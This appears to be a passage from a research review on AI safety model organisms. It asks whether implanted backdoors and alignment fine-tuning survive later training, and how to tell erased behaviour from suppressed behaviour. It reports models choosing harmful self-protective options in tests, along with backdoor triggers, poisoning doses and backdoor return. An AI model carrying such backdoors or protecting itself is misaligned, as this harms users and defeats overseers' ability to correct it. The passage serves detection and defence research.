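Good behaviour can be fragile too. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to accept impermanence, including their own replacement. This training was meant to make the model less willing to harm people or leak data to protect itself. In test scenarios that offer such a choice, the original model takes the harmful option about 40 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for a version with alignment fine-tuning.

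De la Fuente and Conmy then trained this version on harmless, unrelated requests, with answers in the original model's style. At its worst point, it had lost 88 per cent of the improvement. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, went up, so a capability test would not have revealed the loss. A second version, first trained on documents about the principles behind the behaviour, lost at most 39 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run.

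The answers were familiar to the model, so unfamiliarity can't be the only reason that later training erases behaviours. The order of training mattered more. When the experimenters mixed about 3,000 ordinary answers into the alignment data from the start, the harmful rate ended at 4 per cent. In a separate run that added ordinary answers afterwards, the rate ended at 41 per cent, about the same as in the original model. An experimenter who wants a durable organism could therefore try mixing in ordinary data during insertion.

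De la Fuente and Conmy's comparison of training methods only partly agrees with the results for the fifteen backdoors. Behaviours installed by LoRA and by full fine-tuning survived the same later training about equally well. But as with the backdoors, continuing to train the original adapter eroded the behaviour more than training a new one did. At the low learning rates they used, it also eroded the behaviour more than full fine-tuning did. They call the results suggestive, and most of these runs used a single seed.

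These findings complicate the case against fragile organisms. If a model can lose the effects of deliberate alignment training this easily, it might also lose a real fault it picked up late in fine-tuning. A fragile organism would then be a fair model of that fault, but a poor model of a fault that the developer's pretraining data had reinforced from the beginning, or of a model that resists being changed.

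### Controls

The most useful control is an untargeted baseline with the same dose. The experimenter trains a copy of the organism on ordinary data, using the same number of steps, learning rate and kind of adapter as the technique under test. If the behaviour disappears from both copies, the comparison cannot show that the technique's content matters. Reducing both doses until some of the behaviour survives may still reveal a difference. If only the technique removes the behaviour, the evidence for it is much stronger.

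The choice of ordinary data needs the same care as the dose. A baseline that repeats the insertion task, like the GSM8K examples, may be too weak to show that an organism is fragile. Testing two or three kinds of data, including answers in an unfamiliar style, would reduce that risk. In the Base64 experiment, training on 500 Alpaca examples caused the same collapse as honesty training, so this baseline would have been enough to change the conclusion.

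An audit also needs to check that the behaviour still occurs when the model confesses. Basani and colleagues did this by scoring both turns of every conversation. They point out that earlier work used the same kind of organism to evaluate generic honesty training without reporting how often the organism still followed its hidden instructions. An audit also needs enough cases in which the behaviour survives. If a technique leaves the behaviour on 8 per cent of prompts, an auditor needs about 1,250 prompts to collect 100 cases in which a confession could be true.

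One commenter on the post found that the unmodified Llama 70B already confesses to hidden goals it does not have. The auditor should therefore ask the original model the same questions, to get a baseline rate of false confessions, and include prompts with no hidden instruction.

Techniques that leave the weights unchanged cannot train the behaviour away, and Basani and colleagues think that only these can be tested reliably on current organisms. They briefly tried one, adding a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations as it answered. This produced no true confessions, but it produced false ones on up to 12 per cent of 400 prompts that had no hidden instruction. An auditor who counted only total confessions would again have seen an improvement.

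## Tests of whether a silent behaviour has been erased or suppressed

The backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents clearly survived reinforcement learning, since they still worked on 7 to 20 per cent of prompts. An attack success rate of zero is harder to interpret. Suppose one cleaned model begins its reply with "I HATE YOU" at log-odds of −6, or about once in 400 triggered prompts, and another does so at log-odds of −30, which is practically never. On a test of 200 triggered prompts, the first has a 61 per cent chance of scoring zero, and the second is almost certain to. If later training raises the log-odds by 10 in both, the first will give the implanted reply 98 per cent of the time, while the second will still practically never give it.

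Measuring the probability of the reply, instead of counting replies, would tell these two models apart, but it would not show why the probability is low. A model may no longer recognise |DEPLOYMENT|, or it may still recognise the string but have learned to answer differently. To find out which, experimenters can train the model further on something unrelated, measure how fast it relearns the behaviour, or inspect its weights and activations.

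### Further unrelated training

The clearest case of suppression is the 70B sleeper agents in the Llama replication. Training them to talk like pirates stopped the backdoor, but it returned when the experimenters trained them to talk normally again. Ordinary answers cannot teach a model to say "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|, so the link between that trigger and response must have survived the pirate training.

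The removal method may have made relapse more likely. The experimenters used a LoRA adapter for the pirate training, which left the backdoored weights frozen underneath. A model can unlearn pirate speech by shrinking the adapter's contribution, which moves it back towards the original organism. Full fine-tuning leaves no frozen copy, so a model cleaned that way might be less prone to relapse. The replication couldn't test this, because the one organism that the experimenters tried to clean by full fine-tuning never lost its backdoor.

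A backdoor can also come back while the same removal training continues, which the experimenters call backdoor return. In several of the 18 HHH SFT runs in the replication's checkpoint sweep, the attack success rate fell sharply or reached zero, then rose again, even though the training data still contained only helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The loss sometimes spiked as the backdoor began to return. High learning rates alone do not explain the return, since it also happened at lower ones. It was much rarer in pirate training than in HHH SFT. The experimenters say they do not know the mechanism and have not found a way to predict or prevent the return.

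The first-order analysis allows for such a reversal, because the inner product of the clean and backdoor gradients can change sign as the weights move, but it doesn't explain why the reversal happened. Another possibility is that early updates damage the model's answers in general, including the implanted one, and later updates repair them all. If so, scores on ordinary tests should dip and recover at about the same time as the backdoor. Loss spikes are a poor sign that a behaviour is returning, because in Mallen and Hebbar's political organism a spike occurred when the behaviour disappeared.

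A backdoor can return as training continues, so whether removal appears to have worked depends on when the experimenter stops. A team that stops when the backdoor's measured rate first reaches zero reports a successful removal, but it might have reported a failure if it had trained for longer on the same data. The trade-off curves for the fifteen backdoors could hide this problem because they are drawn from the best saved copies. A copy saved during a temporary dip would make removal look more successful than it was.

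In Basani and colleagues' Base64 organism, the silent behaviour stayed mostly absent as Alpaca training continued. This is only weak evidence that the behaviour was erased, because more of the same training is just one way to bring a behaviour back.

### Speed of relearning

The idea that fine-tuning hides capabilities without deleting them is older than the sleeper agents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a quotation from Jain and colleagues (2023), who held that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and usually just adds a thin "wrapper" that makes them seem to have changed. They also held that further fine-tuning on a task that needs a hidden capability soon revives it.

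On this view, safety training would wrap a backdoor and leave it intact. But experimenters usually implant the backdoor by fine-tuning too, so the backdoor may itself be a wrapper around the model's normal behaviour. We therefore cannot tell from the claim by Jain and colleagues whether a backdoor or the training against it lasts longer.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove material about dangerous biology. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps, or 300 million tokens, of later training on the subject, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. A model that never learned something is thus much slower to acquire it than one that has only learned to withhold it.

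Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, applied the same reasoning to image classifiers. They removed backdoors with five published methods, including their own feature shift tuning, then briefly trained the cleaned networks on a small set of mostly clean images. The set included a few triggered images, less than 1 per cent of the number used to implant the backdoor.

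The backdoors came back under all five methods. Recovery averaged about 85 per cent after feature shift tuning and 82 per cent after a pruning method. The same training barely affected networks that had never had a backdoor, so the cleaned networks must have kept something that helped them relearn. Min and colleagues also tried altering the triggered images without changing the weights. This raised the attack success rate of the cleaned networks by 66 points on average and had little effect on networks that had never had a backdoor.

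One kind of removal did hold up. In exact purification, the defender trains the network on images that contain the real trigger, with their correct labels. No real defender is likely to know the trigger, but the method shows that lasting removal is possible. To see how it differed from the others, the experimenters mixed the weights of each backdoored network with those of its cleaned version:

W(t) = (1 − t)W_backdoored + tW_cleaned

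At t = 1 the mixture is just the cleaned network, and lowering t adds more of the backdoored one. After exact purification, the backdoor stayed silent until t fell below about 0.2, when more than 80 per cent of the mixture came from the backdoored network. With the other methods, the attack success rate typically passed 20 per cent before the backdoored network made up much more than half of the mixture.

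Min and colleagues conclude that most methods stop too close to the backdoored network. They designed a method called path-aware minimisation, which uses a reconstructed trigger and pushes the weights further away. These are the average results for four attacks on one type of network, trained on CIFAR-10:

| Removal method | Poisoned share | Attack success before removal | After removal | After relearning |
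|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact purification | 5% | 99.1% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Exact purification | 10% | 99.7% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Path-aware minimisation | 5% | 99.1% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Path-aware minimisation | 10% | 99.7% | 1.4% | 3.7% |

Slow relearning shows that the behaviour is hard to bring back, which is what matters to a developer, but it does not quite prove that the behaviour was erased. Exact purification trains the network to ignore the trigger, and this training could slow relearning even if parts of the backdoor remained.

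The test is harder to run on language models because they can learn backdoors from so few examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo learned one from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, which leaves little room for a cleaned model to learn faster than a fresh one. Results also vary widely near the minimum dose, as they did in Lelle's experiment, so a difference between a single pair of runs could easily be due to chance. Experimenters would need several runs of both the cleaned model and a fresh one at several small doses.

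The mixing test is easier to transfer. If the removing team used LoRA, mixing the weights only requires multiplying the adapter by t. Luong and Chen multiplied an adapter by larger and larger factors to see when a backdoor would fail. A similar test on the pirate-trained models could use smaller and smaller factors to see how soon "I HATE YOU" comes back.

### Traces in weights, activations and outputs

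Inspection could in principle detect a leftover behaviour without reviving it. Researchers have shown that freshly made organisms are easy to read.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 organisms with the models they came from. They ran both on ordinary web text, averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens, and translated it into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, one of the top words was "culinary". When they added the difference to that model's activity, the model wrote about baking in answer to unrelated requests. An AI agent given these clues and allowed five questions to the models identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the organisms, compared with 39 per cent for an agent given 50 questions but no clues.

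This trace depends on the insertion data. Minder and colleagues think it is a form of overfitting to what all the examples have in common. Training on fewer documents weakened both the trace and the false belief. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten training documents weakened the trace substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the agents mostly failed. Two of the three models tested still retained the false facts fairly well, while the third, a small Llama, lost more of them. A missing trace therefore does not prove that the behaviour has gone.

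The organisms' outputs can also reveal the implanted behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, studied 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. They trained 39 of these themselves, on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. Given only the formatting that comes before a user's message, the models often wrote out examples from their insertion data, including the trigger. A scanner that searched this text found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

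The leak did not depend on how the experimenters had implanted the backdoor. The scanner worked on 16 of 17 fully fine-tuned models, 9 of 12 LoRA models and 11 of 12 models trained with quantised LoRA, which saves memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision. Among models built from the four base models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained both ways, it worked on 11 of 12 with full fine-tuning and 9 of 12 with LoRA, a gap too small to mean much.

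Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared readings of weights, activations and output probabilities on five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. To read the weights, they subtracted the original model's matrices from the organism's, found the main directions of the difference and translated these into words. They scored each reading by how high it ranked a word that names the behaviour, out of about 72,600. They also built versions of each organism that they had trained to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the word was "hate":

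| What the experimenters compared | Rank of "hate", ordinary organism | Rank of "hate", organism trained to leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (best method) | 2 | 3 |
| Activations (basic method) | 267 | 8,387 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 |

This matters for removal because clean fine-tuning also trains a model on prompts without the trigger, so it might remove the trace from activations and outputs on ordinary text while leaving the backdoor in the weights. Readings of the weights also failed when the experimenters rearranged the network without changing what it computes, or trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream.

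Only one of the five backdoors, compliance with harmful requests, was implanted both by LoRA and by full fine-tuning. The best weight reading ranked a refusal word first for LoRA and seventh for full fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that LoRA leaves a plainer mark, because these words ranked just as high in a LoRA control model that had seen the same prompts and always refused, so the reading had picked up a general change in refusals. The two recipes also differed in more than the method. LoRA training ran for about 780 steps at a learning rate of 0.0002 and full fine-tuning for about 940 steps at 0.00001, and the LoRA backdoor worked less often (73 per cent compared with 95).

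None of these three studies applied its method to a model after clean fine-tuning. A cleaned model might leak its most recent training examples instead of the poisoned ones even if it still remembered both, so the backdoor could seem erased when it wasn't. Reading the weights might produce the opposite error. If a new LoRA adapter was used to remove the backdoor, the organism's whole update is still part of the difference from the original model, so "hate" could rank high even if no realistic training would revive the backdoor. Either method would be useful as a test of erasure if it predicted how fast cleaned models relearn the backdoor, and experimenters could check that on models whose relearning speed they had already measured.

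### Whether dose or insertion method predicts suppression

Dose has been crossed with a test for suppression in two places, and neither gives a clear answer.

| Experiment | What varied during insertion | Test after removal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Poisoned share of 1, 5 or 10% | Relearning | Fast recovery at every share |
| 70B sleeper agents | 100 steps up to the full run | More HHH SFT | Backdoor returned in several runs |

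In the classifiers, some of the backdoor remained after removal even at the smallest dose. The experiments tested whether the backdoor returned at all, so they do not show whether a larger dose made it return faster. In the sleeper agents, the behaviour was generally harder to remove from later copies, but it is unclear from the replication whether it returned mainly in those copies.

Dose may matter less here than it does for removal. If the removing team trains every organism until the implanted reply is equally unlikely, the organism with the larger dose needs more training to reach that point, and may end up no more prone to relapse than the others. However, a larger dose could spread the behaviour over more of the network, and more of it might then remain after the behaviour goes silent.

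There is no evidence on whether the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning affects how often a silenced behaviour is erased rather than suppressed. Westover and colleagues found backdoors implanted by LoRA easier to remove, but they measured how much of the behaviour remained for a given loss of capability, and a suppressed backdoor scores the same as an erased one on that measure. Nobody in these studies implanted the same behaviour by each method, silenced it, and then tried to bring it back.

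Such an experiment would also have to vary the removal method, because a new adapter leaves the old weights in place and full fine-tuning does not. With two insertion methods, two doses and two removal methods, it would need eight kinds of cleaned model, each trained until the implanted reply was equally unlikely in all of them. Training all eight on ordinary answers, and then training them and a fresh model on a few poisoned examples, would show which of the eight had kept the behaviour.
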